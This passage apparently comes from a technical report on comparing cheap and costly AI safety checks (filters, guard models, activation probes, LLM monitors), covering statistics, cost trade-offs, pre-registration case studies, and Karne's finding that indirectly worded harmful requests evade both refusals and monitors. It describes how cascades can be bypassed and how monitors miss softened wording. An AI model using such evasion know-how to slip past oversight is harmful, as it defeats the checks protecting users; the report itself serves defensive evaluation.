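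Even a small *r* matters if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark by subject, which gave 14 groups of about 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, *r* was only 0.036, but that raised the number of questions needed from 433 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The gap between those two models came mainly from a few subjects.

Running the same case several times also creates groups. In Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, language models translated planning problems into a formal language, then reviewed and rewrote their own translations. The review repaired 159 wrong translations and broke 254 correct ones. Treating these 413 changes as independent coin tosses gives a *z* of 4.7, which would be overwhelming evidence against the review. However,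 the 2,400 translations came from only 300 problems, eight for each. In the worst case, where all eight translations of a problem always change in the same way, *z* drops to 1.65 and p is about 0.10. The correct *z* is probably between these two values.

A team can avoid estimating *r* by resampling whole groups. It draws templates at random with replacement, keeps every case from each one, recalculates wins minus losses, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval, which is unreliable if there are only a handful of templates.

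### No significant benefit, or no useful benefit

Suppose the reviewer wins ten of 20 disagreements and loses ten. The p-value is 1, but 20 disagreements are too few to conclude that the reviewer adds nothing. The 95% confidence interval for its true share of wins runs from 27% to 73%. If the reviewer were right in 70% of disagreements, a test with 20 of them would fail to reach significance 58% of the time.

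To show that there is no useful benefit, the team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses the smallest difference it would care about, say half a percentage point of accuracy in either direction. It then calculates an interval for the real difference:

(wins − losses) / *N* ± 1.645 × √(wins + losses) / *N*

If the whole interval lies within the chosen limits, the team can call the mechanisms equivalent for its purposes. The multiplier 1.645 gives a 90% interval, the usual choice because checking it against the limits amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. If the team only needs to show that the costlier mechanism is not usefully better, it can ignore the interval's lower end.

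At 97% agreement, about 670 requests produce 20 disagreements. If those split evenly, the interval is ±1.1 percentage points, so the team can't rule out a gain twice as large as the half-point gain it cares about. With 150 wins and 150 losses in 10,000 requests, the interval shrinks to ±0.28 points, well within the half-point limits. If the mechanisms are equally accurate, an equivalence test needs about 10,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than half a point, and about 25 times as many for a tenth of a point.

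The limits have to concern something the team actually cares about, though, and overall accuracy often isn't it.

### From counts to a decision

In the earlier 10,000-request example, one tie of 150 wins and 150 losses came with ten fewer catches and ten fewer false alarms. A costlier mechanism that flags more could also tie with the baseline on the same requests. Its 150 wins would be 40 harmful requests that only it caught and 110 false alarms that only the baseline raised. Its 150 losses would be 10 harmful requests that only the baseline caught and 140 false alarms that only the costlier mechanism raised.

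Overall accuracy hasn't changed, and the two mechanisms would pass the equivalence test above. But among the 200 harmful requests there are 40 wins and 10 losses (p < 0.0001). Recall rises from 60% to 75%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 8 to 22 points. Among the harmless requests there are 110 wins and 140 losses (p = 0.06). The interval for the change in false alarms runs from one fewer to 61 more, so a report that they "did not increase significantly" would not show that they stayed the same.

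If the costlier mechanism charges $0.05 for each request it examines, the options look like this:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Cost of the costlier mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 120 | 200 | $0 |
| Replacement | 150 | 230 | $500 |
| Add-on | 160 | 340 | $484 |
| Recheck of the baseline's flags | 110 | 90 | $16 |

A replacement catches 30 more harmful requests and raises 30 more false alarms. It costs $500 / 30, or $16.67, per extra catch. An add-on catches 40 more and raises 140 more false alarms, at $12.10 per extra catch. (It costs slightly less to run because it can skip the 320 requests that the baseline has already flagged.)

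The add-on looks cheaper only because this calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms. If each one costs $2 in staff time, the price per extra catch is $18.67 for the replacement and $19.10 for the add-on. These averages could still mislead, because the choice between the two depends on the price of the additional catches. Going from the replacement to the add-on saves $16 and yields 10 more catches, but it also adds 110 false alarms at a cost of $220, so each additional catch costs $20.40. A team that would pay $50 to stop a harmful request should choose the add-on, despite its higher average price.

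These prices also depend on how common harmful requests are. In this example they make up 2% of all requests. If they made up only 0.02%, and each mechanism's recall stayed the same, the add-on would cost about $1,200 per extra catch, excluding the cost of false alarms. A price measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the price in ordinary use.

#### Weighting by severity

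So far every harmful request has counted the same. Suppose the 40 requests that only the replacement catches are insults, and the 10 that only the baseline catches are requests for help with weapons. If the team counts a weapons request as ten insults, the replacement gains 40 and loses 100, so the team should reject it. The same is true at any weight above four. The add-on keeps the baseline's catches, so it still gains 40.

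The team still has to judge whether catching 40 insults is worth $484 and 140 false alarms. If one of the 40 were instead a request for a working bomb recipe, many teams would readily accept both, but their decision would then depend on a single case. With a weight of 100 for that request and 1 for each of the others, the total gain is 139 and its standard error is about 100, nearly all of which comes from that request. A repeat of the trial could easily contain no such request, or two. Before relying on the total, the team should look for more cases of the severe kind.

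The weights are uncertain too. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models rate the severity of AI coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference rating was 2, but the models' ratings ranged from 1 to 8. Turning ratings into weights takes further judgement, because a 10 means a catastrophe, which is surely more than ten times as bad as a 1. A team can recalculate the decision with several plausible sets of weights. If the answer changes, the team should report that instead of picking one set.

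### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers have tried to summarise such tables in one number. Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, proposed the net reclassification improvement, or NRI, for cases where doctors add a new measurement to an existing estimate of risk. It compares how many people move to a higher or lower risk category:

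NRI = P(up | ill) − P(down | ill) + P(down | well) − P(up | well)

where P(up | ill) is the share of people with the disease whose category rises, and so on. Like a test on disagreements, it uses only the people whose category changes. With just two categories, flag and pass, it is the rise in recall minus the rise in the false positive rate. For the replacement above, that is 30/200 − 30/9,800, or 0.147.

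The measure spread quickly. By 2013, about 800 papers had cited the original and used the term, according to *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013). Kerr and colleagues object that the measure adds two quantities with no common meaning. The sum isn't a proportion of patients, for example, since it can be as high as 2. In a study of heart disease with 5,878 participants, adding a scan of calcium in the arteries gave an NRI of 0.164 at a threshold of 10% risk. The scan improved classification for people who went on to have heart disease (+0.191) but slightly worsened it for the rest (−0.027), who made up over 96% of the participants. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the result was −0.020, so the scan moved more people to the wrong category than to the right one.

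That doesn't prove that the scan was useless, because a missed heart attack may well be worse than an unnecessary treatment. But NRI fixes how many false alarms one extra catch is worth, without anyone having chosen the number. In the 10,000-request example the number is 49, because there are 49 harmless requests for every harmful one. If harm were rarer, it would be higher. Weighting by group size changes the number to one, which is just as arbitrary and takes the team back to plain accuracy. Kerr and colleagues show that a version with explicit weights equals the change in "net benefit", the value of the catches minus the harm from the false alarms. So for two categories, NRI is either a new name for old quantities or a decision with hidden weights.

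Other critics found that NRI can indicate an improvement when the added measurement contains no information. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, used simulated records of 10,000 people. They fitted a risk model to about 400 of them, added four markers that were pure noise, and tested the result on everyone else. In 100 repetitions, the two-category NRI showed a significant improvement 82 times, and a version without categories did so 62 times. The change in AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one) never showed a significant improvement. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, found that a model could seem, when judged by NRI, to improve even on the model that had generated the data, without any added measured information. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015),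 in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, traced large NRI values to poorly fitting risk models.

This can happen when only the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold of the team's filter raised recall by ten points and the false positive rate by two, an NRI of +0.08, but AUC would not have changed because the scores stayed the same. A noisy model can likewise put more people above a fixed threshold without ranking them any better.

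### Running the costlier mechanism on fewer cases

In the last row of the options table, the costlier mechanism examines only what the baseline flags, which costs $16 instead of about $500. Engineers call this a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give its cost per case as

cost of first check + *f* × cost of second check

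where *f* is the share of harmless cases that the first check sends on. They leave out harmful cases because these make up so little of real traffic.

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades on requests about biological weapons. The second check was a classifier as large as the protected model. The best first checks were an activation probe and a copy of the protected model with only its last layer retrained. With either one, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every request, with no significant loss in performance.

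The saving is partly an estimate, because publishing the true costs would have revealed confidential details of the model. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that a probe costs 0.1% as much as the protected model. If the probe sends 5% of harmless requests to the second check, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the protected model's cost. The second check accounts for almost all of that, so a somewhat more expensive probe would barely change the total.

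At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two checks made different mistakes, so the probe removed many requests that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have rightly caught. The cascade is riskier against an attacker, because anyone who can make the probe confident that a request is safe can bypass the large classifier. The experiment didn't test this, because its attack prompts came from people working against other defences.

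Apollo Research measured the cost of judging coding agents at $0.04 per session for a cheap judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and $0.89 for a panel of three leading models from different companies. It didn't test a cascade, but if the cheap judge read every session and passed the most suspicious 5% to the panel, the cost would be about $0.085 per session, less than a tenth of the panel's price. Nearly half of that $0.085 would go to the cheap judge, so sending even fewer sessions to the panel would save little.

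A cascade can't catch a harmful case that its first check doesn't send to the second. If the first check sends on 95% of harmful cases, and the second would catch 80% if it ran on all of them, the cascade catches between 75% and 80%. The team therefore has to choose the first check's threshold before it collects disagreements, and should audit a random sample of the cases that never reach the second check.

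### Keeping a mechanism as a backup

A costlier mechanism that adds nothing today might still be useful as a backup if the baseline fails. A software update could break the filter, the company that hosts it could have an outage, or an attacker could find a phrase that always gets past it. A test on ordinary disagreements doesn't measure this benefit.

The costlier mechanism's value as a backup depends on how often the baseline fails. In the 10,000-request example, it catches 150 of the 200 harmful requests by itself. If the baseline is down 1% of the time, the backup catches an average of 1.5 harmful requests per 10,000 during those outages. Running it on every request costs $500, or about $333 for each of those catches. If the team notices outages immediately and runs the backup only then, each catch costs about $3.33. Outages that set off an alarm therefore justify having a backup ready,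 but not running it on every request.

Silent failures are a better reason to run the backup continuously, but they need different evidence. The backup's overall recall of 75% is too optimistic a guide, because it caught only 40 of the 80 harmful requests that the baseline missed (50%). Its recall could be lower still on attacks designed to beat the baseline. The team can measure this by running the backup on attacks that get past the baseline. It can also disable or damage the baseline in a copy of the system and measure how much harm the backup stops. Records of past failures would show how often either kind of failure happens and how long it lasts.

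The backup also has to keep working through whatever disabled the baseline. Two judges that run on the same company's servers will go down together, and the same trick may work on two that share a model. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the rating errors of some Claude models, and of 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Its reference ratings also came from language models, and any mistakes in them would inflate all the measured correlations. Still, averaging the ratings of different models consistently worked better than asking one model several times, and the best combinations always mixed companies. A backup from another developer is therefore a safer choice, though the team would have to test it on the baseline's known failures.

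An always-on backup that can block requests raises 140 extra false alarms per 10,000 requests, whether or not the baseline ever fails. One compromise is to run it on a random 1% of traffic without letting it block anything. For a service with a million requests a day, this costs $500 a day instead of $50,000. If the baseline silently stopped flagging, the number of sampled requests flagged only by the backup would rise from about 180 a day to 380. The team would know within a day that something had broken, but the service would already have answered that day's harmful requests.

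## Fixing the test before seeing the results

The p-values in the previous section are correct only if the team would have done the same calculation whatever the labels had shown. But a team that has spent months on a reviewer will look hard at a disappointing result, and it will usually find something wrong with the test. It then fixes the problem, reruns the analysis, and stops looking for problems if the new result is good. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having the team record its hypothesis, analysis and decision rule before it sees any results.

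### How a null result turns positive

The team in the running example can influence its result in at least six ways. It can pick a weak baseline, or adjust the filter's threshold after looking at the disagreements. It can choose whether an abstention or a "controversial" verdict counts as a flag or a pass. It can replace an adjudicator whose labels seem wrong, report only the kind of request on which the reviewer did well, or stop labelling while the reviewer is ahead.

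A single choice in the analysis can change whether the result is statistically significant. In the earlier example with 150 wins, 110 losses and 40 undecidable cases, leaving out the 40 gives a p-value below 0.02, while counting them as losses gives a p-value of 1.

Trying several versions adds to the risk even if each one is reasonable. Suppose the reviewer and the filter are equally accurate, so every disagreement is a coin toss. One test then has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the reviewer's favour. Now the team sorts the disagreements into six kinds of harm and tests each kind separately. The six tests use different cases, so the chance that at least one of them favours the reviewer is

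1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 14%

Adding a seventh test, on all the disagreements together, raises this to at most 16%, because that test reuses the same cases. Stopping early increases the risk more. If the team checks the score after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant lead, the risk in a single test rises from 2.5% to nearly 10%. A team that does this for each of the six kinds of harm has about a 46% chance of wrongly concluding that the reviewer is better on at least one of them.

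A standard correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But the team has to know how many tests it would have been willing to run, and it can't reconstruct that afterwards.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, illustrates how much results can vary with choices about design and analysis. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of that spread surely reflects real differences between models, but a researcher who reported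 only a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

### A model registration

Suppose the team is considering the reviewer as an add-on, so that only the requests it flags and the filter passes matter. The registration might look like this:

| Item | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to run the reviewer alongside the filter |
| Baseline | The filter's version and frozen threshold, and any other cheap checks the team tried |
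| Reviewer | The exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the number of retries |
| Cases | Live requests from the four weeks after registration, with at most one per jailbreak template |
| Disagreement | The reviewer flags and the filter passes; "controversial" counts as a flag and a timeout as a pass |
| Labels | Two people label each case without seeing the verdicts, and a third settles splits; "undecidable" counts as harmless |
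| Minimum sample | 500 disagreements drawn at random, mixed with 250 cases on which the mechanisms agree |
| Stopping point | Nobody counts the results until all the labels are in |
| Main result | The number of harmful requests among the 500 |
| Rule | 68 or more: adopt the reviewer. 38 or fewer: drop it. Otherwise: keep the filter alone for now |
| Other analyses | Results by kind of harm, reported as exploratory |
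| History | How many prompts and models the team tried, and on which data |
| Changes | The team reports every departure from the plan, with the reason and the result under the original plan |

The numbers in the rule come from costs. Take the prices in the previous section: $0.05 for each request the reviewer reads, $2 for a false alarm, and $50 as the value of stopping a harmful request. The unlabelled trial on 100,000 requests showed that the reviewer alone flags 1,400. As an add-on it would read the 97,320 requests that the filter passes, at a cost of $4,866, or about $3.48 per extra flag. The share of extra flags that must be harmful for the reviewer to pay for itself is

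break-even share = (cost of a false alarm + running cost per extra flag) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)

which is 5.48 / 52, or 10.5%. In a sample of 500, that is about 53 harmful requests. A reviewer that only breaks even would reach 68 less than 2.5% of the time, and it would score 38 or fewer just as rarely.

The minimum sample depends on what the team wants to detect. If 15% of the extra flags are harmful, 500 labels give the team an 83% chance of reaching the adoption threshold. With 200 labels and a threshold recalculated to match, the chance would be below 50%. At the rate in the trial, the team needs about 36,000 requests to collect 500 disagreements of this kind. If the rate has changed by the time of the test, the team should recalculate the two thresholds from the formula before anyone looks at the labels.

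Sometimes the team can drop the reviewer without labelling anything. If the reviewer alone flagged only 90 requests in 100,000, then even if all 90 were harmful, stopping them would be worth $4,500, which is less than the reviewer costs to run.

The team also needs a rule for results between 39 and 67, or it will decide what an unclear result means after seeing it. Here the team chooses the filter by default, because the reviewer costs more. It could instead plan a second batch of labels, if it fixes the batch size and the new thresholds at the start. Vaccaro's template allows such staged designs on the same condition. The team should also say in advance whether a rare but very severe catch would override the count. Otherwise one alarming example found after labeling can reverse the decision.

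### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medicine adopted registration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychology followed after its replication crisis. Vaccaro recounts that a large project in 2015 repeated published psychology experiments and got significant results in 36% of attempts, although 97% of the originals had reported them. Registered psychology studies now tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. That fits with less selective reporting, although researchers who choose to register may also differ in other ways.

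Machine learning has a different safeguard, the held-out test set, which developers are not supposed to look at while they build a model. It works less well for the kind of study in this report, where the researcher also designs the test. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues adapted registration to predictive modelling.

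Pre-registration has not become routine. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) notes that since 2020 MSR, a software engineering conference, has accepted study plans for review before the results exist, and that several other venues in that field do the same. In machine learning, Vaccaro was still asking conferences in 2026 to encourage or require registration, or at least to ask authors whether they had registered and, if not, why. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

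### What each kind of record proves

Registering a plan on a public site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted leaves a dated copy with an independent organisation. The researcher can't quietly replace that copy, and readers can compare it with the published paper. But nobody at the registry checks whether the plan is good or whether the researcher had already run the experiment.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the data exist, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the results however they turn out. Of the three forms, only this one gives an outsider a chance to catch a bad design in time. It also removes the incentive to find a positive result. Review takes months, though, so a registered report rarely suits a team that has to decide about a filter within weeks.

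The third form is self-registration, in which researchers keep the plan in their own files and rely on a date or a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the team sends the hash to an outsider before the test, it can later prove that the plan hasn't changed. Otherwise, it could have written the plan and computed the hash after the test.

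Two recent studies took this third route. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, fixed their plan in a hashed file in their own repository, without a third-party registry, and promise to release the protocol on publication. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, relied on the dates in a version-control system, which records each change to a set of files. After finishing the analysis, Asjad rewrote that record once to tidy up author names. Asjad disclosed this, published a table matching old entries to new ones, and placed a copy in a public archive. This is about as open as one can be about such a change, but readers still have to take more on trust than they would with a registry.

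A company can get most of the benefit of a registry without publishing its plans. It can send the hash to an auditor, a customer, or a department that doesn't report to the team.

### Four registered studies

#### Safety inside a scaffold

Gringras tested whether language models behave less safely inside a scaffold, software that wraps a model in extra steps. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct access and with three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. The plan, registered on OSF, was to call a scaffold equivalent to direct access if their results were within two percentage points of each other.

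Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With so many answers, these differences were statistically significant, but they were also within the margin. An author who chose the test after seeing the results could have reported either that scaffolds reduce safety or that they make no practical difference. The third scaffold, which splits a task among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras found that splitting a multiple-choice question often removed its answer options, so the change in the question may explain part of this drop.

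Gringras had registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then realised that they didn't measure it. An addendum to the registration added a proper sycophancy benchmark, and the old questions became a control task with no safety content. Gringras also fixed the plan for a later experiment on question format in advance, but labels that experiment exploratory because the main results had prompted it.

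The choice of scorer would have mattered as much as any other decision. Gringras used a language-model judge to decide whether a model had refused. Using a simpler list of keywords instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

#### A table of deviations

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether chatbots withhold medical information from patients that they give to doctors. The study had eight registered hypotheses and covered 60 clinical scenarios and six models, with 3,600 responses in the main run. A table at the end lists the registered plan for each hypothesis, what Gringras did, and how the two differed.

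Some of the differences between the plan and the analysis are large. The plan required a detailed evaluation of every response in the main run and excluded pilot data. The analysis used 785 detailed scores, 540 from a pilot and 245 from the main run. For the first hypothesis, that models leave out important information, all six models passed in the analysis as run. Under the registered method, five passed and GPT-5.2 failed, with a p-value of 0.08.

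The most serious deviation concerns a disagreement between a cheap mechanism and a costlier one. A fast judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every response. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the six models under test, evaluated responses in detail using a physician's checklist. Both judges scored 767 of the responses. Opus found a harmful omission in 551 of them. The fast judge found none in 477 of those 551, and it gave the higher score only once.

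The plan called for Gringras to check Opus's agreement with physicians and revise Opus's instructions if kappa was below 0.60. Gringras never ran this check. Two physicians graded 100 responses, but Opus had scored only seven of them. On those seven, Opus's average omission score was 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00.

This doesn't prove that Opus was wrong. The physicians weren't neutral, because they used the fast judge's rubric, which gives at most 1 point to an answer that refuses but points to usable help. The main finding, that models tell doctors more, was also significant under both scorers, although the gap was 0.38 points with Opus and 0.22 with the fast judge. But the comparison that could have settled which scorer to believe is missing, and readers know this only because the registration listed it.

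#### A search through 3,520 rules

Mo and colleagues studied a way to save computing power. While a reasoning model works through a problem in writing, software repeatedly asks it for its current answer and stops it early if the answer stays the same several times in a row. The study is about correct mathematics, not harm, but its design suits any mechanism that needs little computing power and has many possible settings.

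The researchers defined 3,520 versions of the stopping rule and three sets of pass criteria, called gates. To pass the strictest gate, a rule had to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and save at least 10% of the text the model would have written. The other two gates allowed losses of 2 and 3.5 points but required savings of 20% and 30%. A rule also had to save text in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. The researchers promised not to relax the gates, and to report the result if no rule passed.

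On the largest part of the data, 478 rules passed the strictest gate. On the part that the researchers had reserved for choosing a rule, none of the 3,520 passed any gate. A study that used only the first part could have announced a success. Some of the difference may be noise, because the reserved part contained only six and eight problems from two of the three benchmarks. The researchers then put a different method, DEER, through the same gates. It stops the model on the basis of its confidence in a trial answer, and it passed all three. At the strictest it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2%, so the gates were not impossible to pass. (One line in the appendix says that the strictest gate was empty for DEER too, which contradicts the main results.)

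#### A monitor that had to qualify

Wu used registration for a decision about deploying an observer that reads the daily output of an AI agent system and looks for errors disguised as normal content. In one incident, the agent had turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The observer applies five simple text rules to each document, and a language-model judge reads the document only if at least one rule fires.

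The observer first ran for 26 days in shadow mode, in which its verdicts had no effect. Before reading the results, Wu wrote down three conditions for letting it lower quality scores and alert a person: it had to have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, have made at least one confirmed catch or had a clean period, and cost almost nothing on quiet days. The observer flagged nothing in those 26 days, met all three conditions, and went live.

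A detector that never flags anything would also have met these conditions, because they protected users from excessive flagging but didn't require the observer to catch any errors. The only evidence that the observer worked came from a separate test on stored examples. It caught all six past failures it had been built to catch, raised no false alarms on four normal documents, and missed all four failures of a new kind. A better condition would have required it to catch some planted errors during the shadow period.

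The formal procedure did have a side benefit. Wu tested the switch before going live and found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting. Without that test, the observer would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was active.

### Plans that cost their authors a result

Registering a plan matters most when researchers would rather have analyzed or reported their results differently. Wu's observer flagged nothing in its 12 recorded days of live operation, so its precision was zero divided by zero. The plan required Wu to report this as undefined, rather than as 100% precision or an absence of false accusations. The plan also excluded the first live day, because a data field that identified the mode was not yet in place.

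Mo and colleagues would have come close to a positive result with another reasonable method. Their plan gave equal weight to every combination of model, benchmark and seed, and the largest saving within the one-point limit was 0.2%. Weighting every problem equally would have made it 9.13%, just short of the 10% they required. Researchers without a plan might have switched to the second method and lowered the requirement to 9%. Mo and colleagues report both figures and call the gate empty.

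Asjad tested whether language models that tidy up decompiled code (program code reconstructed from a finished program, with the original names lost) recover more of the original names in textbook functions than in newly written ones. The difference went in the predicted direction, and one method gave a 95% interval that excluded zero. But the plan had named two other tests as decisive, and these gave p-values of 0.079 and 0.081, so Asjad reports the result as undecided.

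### Objections to registration

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of an experiment is a reason to register it, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. But a rerun of the published version will probably give the same result, and it won't reveal the others. Publishing the code isn't enough either, for the same reason. The objection to registration is weaker still for tests on disagreements, because they need expert labels, which aren't cheap even if the verdicts are.

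A dishonest or careless researcher can also run the experiment first and register it afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the history of pilot tests and state that data collection hasn't begun, which makes lying riskier but not impossible. A team with live traffic can guard against this better by registering a test on requests that users will send next month, because it can't have seen results for requests that don't exist yet. The team could still have tuned the reviewer on similar traffic, but that is legitimate development.

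Critics also complain that registration favours significance tests over estimates and predictions. The model registration above is a counterexample, since its rule is based on costs and its main result is a count. A plan can just as well fix an interval, an equivalence margin or a method of scoring forecasts.

The worry about exploration is more serious. Many discoveries about language models began when somebody noticed something odd, and a team that only runs planned tests will notice less. Vaccaro answers that researchers remain free to explore, as long as they label what they find and confirm it in a new registered test. This is demanding for a safety team, which needs new disagreements and new labels to confirm a finding and may have to act before it has them. If exploration turns up an attack that gets past the filter, the team should block it at once and use the registered test to decide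 whether to pay for the reviewer permanently.

Finally, a registered test covers only one prompt, one model and one threshold out of many. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of versions with a rule for combining them. A team choosing a single reviewer to deploy needs this less, because it will use the version it tests.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

A precise plan can still be a bad one. One of Asjad's registered rules required a p-value below 0.05 from a test on five pairs. Even five wins and no losses would give a p-value of 0.0625, so no data could have met the criterion. The plan also relied on a program that checks whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The plan required an informative result for 20% of pairs, but the program gave one for only 9.2% of Asjad's, which made three of the six hypotheses untestable. Asjad estimates that an afternoon's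 trial on a single example would have exposed this problem.

Two other errors were harder to notice. Asjad wanted to know whether the model infers names from the code in front of it or recalls them from training, so he tested whether scrambling the names in the input made the output worse. But the first version of the scrambling replaced each name consistently, turning every "a" into "b", for example, so the code kept the same structure and was as easy to follow as before. Asjad wrote a full draft based on this test before discovering that the scrambling had removed none of the information it was supposed to remove. The second error was an estimate of how well random guessing would do that was too high by 0.074 on the study's similarity scale, enough to make real recovery of names look like chance.

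All the numbers were calculated correctly. Asjad calls the two results "correct answers to the wrong question" and points out that neither registration nor running the experiment again could have caught either error, because each would have reproduced the wrong comparison exactly. Outside readers of near-final drafts found both errors.

A disagreement test can go wrong in the same way. A team may register every detail but still choose an adjudicator that shares the reviewer's blind spots, or a baseline that nobody would seriously use. Before registering, the team can check for such faults by running a few dozen cases with known answers through the whole process, including some that should count as wins and some as losses. If the labellers mark the planted losses as wins, the team has found the fault while it can still change the plan. Before labelling starts, the team should also show the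 plan to somebody who had no part in building the reviewer, since Asjad's readers found the errors only after the experiments were over.

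## Guard models and activation probes against cheaper checks

A guard model or probe that screens requests can be compared with the chatbot's own refusals, which require no extra computation. Karne compared seven monitors with this baseline and separately measured their recall on the requests that the chatbot would have answered, which are the only ones where a monitor can prevent harm.

### Recall on the requests the model answers

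Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The three versions ask for the same thing and differ only in how openly they state the harmful aim. Two language models checked the rewrites, and two people checked a sample of 100. One person judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%. They could usually pick out the indirect version but often mixed up the other two.

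The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne sent it each version of a request eight times and counted the version as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in the blunt version, 71 in the direct version and 340 in the indirect version. The model refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and for 297 of these requests, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

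The monitors were four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard. Latent Guard scores a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Each monitor used the threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table gives recall on the indirect versions. Its last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that the monitor missed and the model answered.

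| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

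Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones at all three levels of explicitness. The ratio of the first share to the second ranged from 1.1 to 6.4.

The usual summary figures don't show this gap. On the indirect versions, the attention probe had an AUC of 0.92, so it usually scored harmful requests above harmless ones, but it caught only 22% of the harmful requests that the model answered. Overall recall can also rank monitors differently from the number of answered requests they catch. The attention probe flagged 45% of all the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard 40%, but Qwen3Guard caught about 88 of the requests the model answered and the probe about 75. With blunt wording, overall recall barely measures added value. WildGuard flagged about 640 of the 647 blunt requests, and the model would have refused all but nine of those.

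Karne's comparison is close to a disagreement test on harmful requests. A win is a request that the model answers and the monitor flags, and a loss is one that the model refuses and the monitor misses. On the indirect versions of the requests, WildGuard had about 160 wins and 115 losses, while Llama Guard 3 had about 14 wins and 226 losses. The losses do no damage as long as the model keeps refusing. Karne did not make this comparison for harmless requests. Each monitor flags 1% of them, but the results don't show how many of the flagged requests the model would have refused anyway.

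The sample can show which monitors handle indirect wording best, but not how much harm they would prevent in real use. A language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, and nobody knows how often users phrase harmful requests that way. Karne also dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, because the rewriting model refused to rewrite them. The lowest ratio on indirect requests, for gpt-oss-safeguard, has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 1.3, so this guard may have no gap on them. Its ratio on directly worded requests was 2.0. Its verdicts changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. With a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, the four guards' ratios on indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

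### Why the model and the monitors miss the same requests

The answered requests in each column differ from the refused ones, so the model might be answering milder requests, which the guards would also be less likely to flag. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. The ratio, averaged over the four guards, was above one in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. The answered requests could still be milder than the refused ones within a category.

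In a second experiment, Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Adding that difference to the guard's activations for other indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. When Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests only, the share still rose to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. The experiment used only this guard, so it is weaker evidence about the others.

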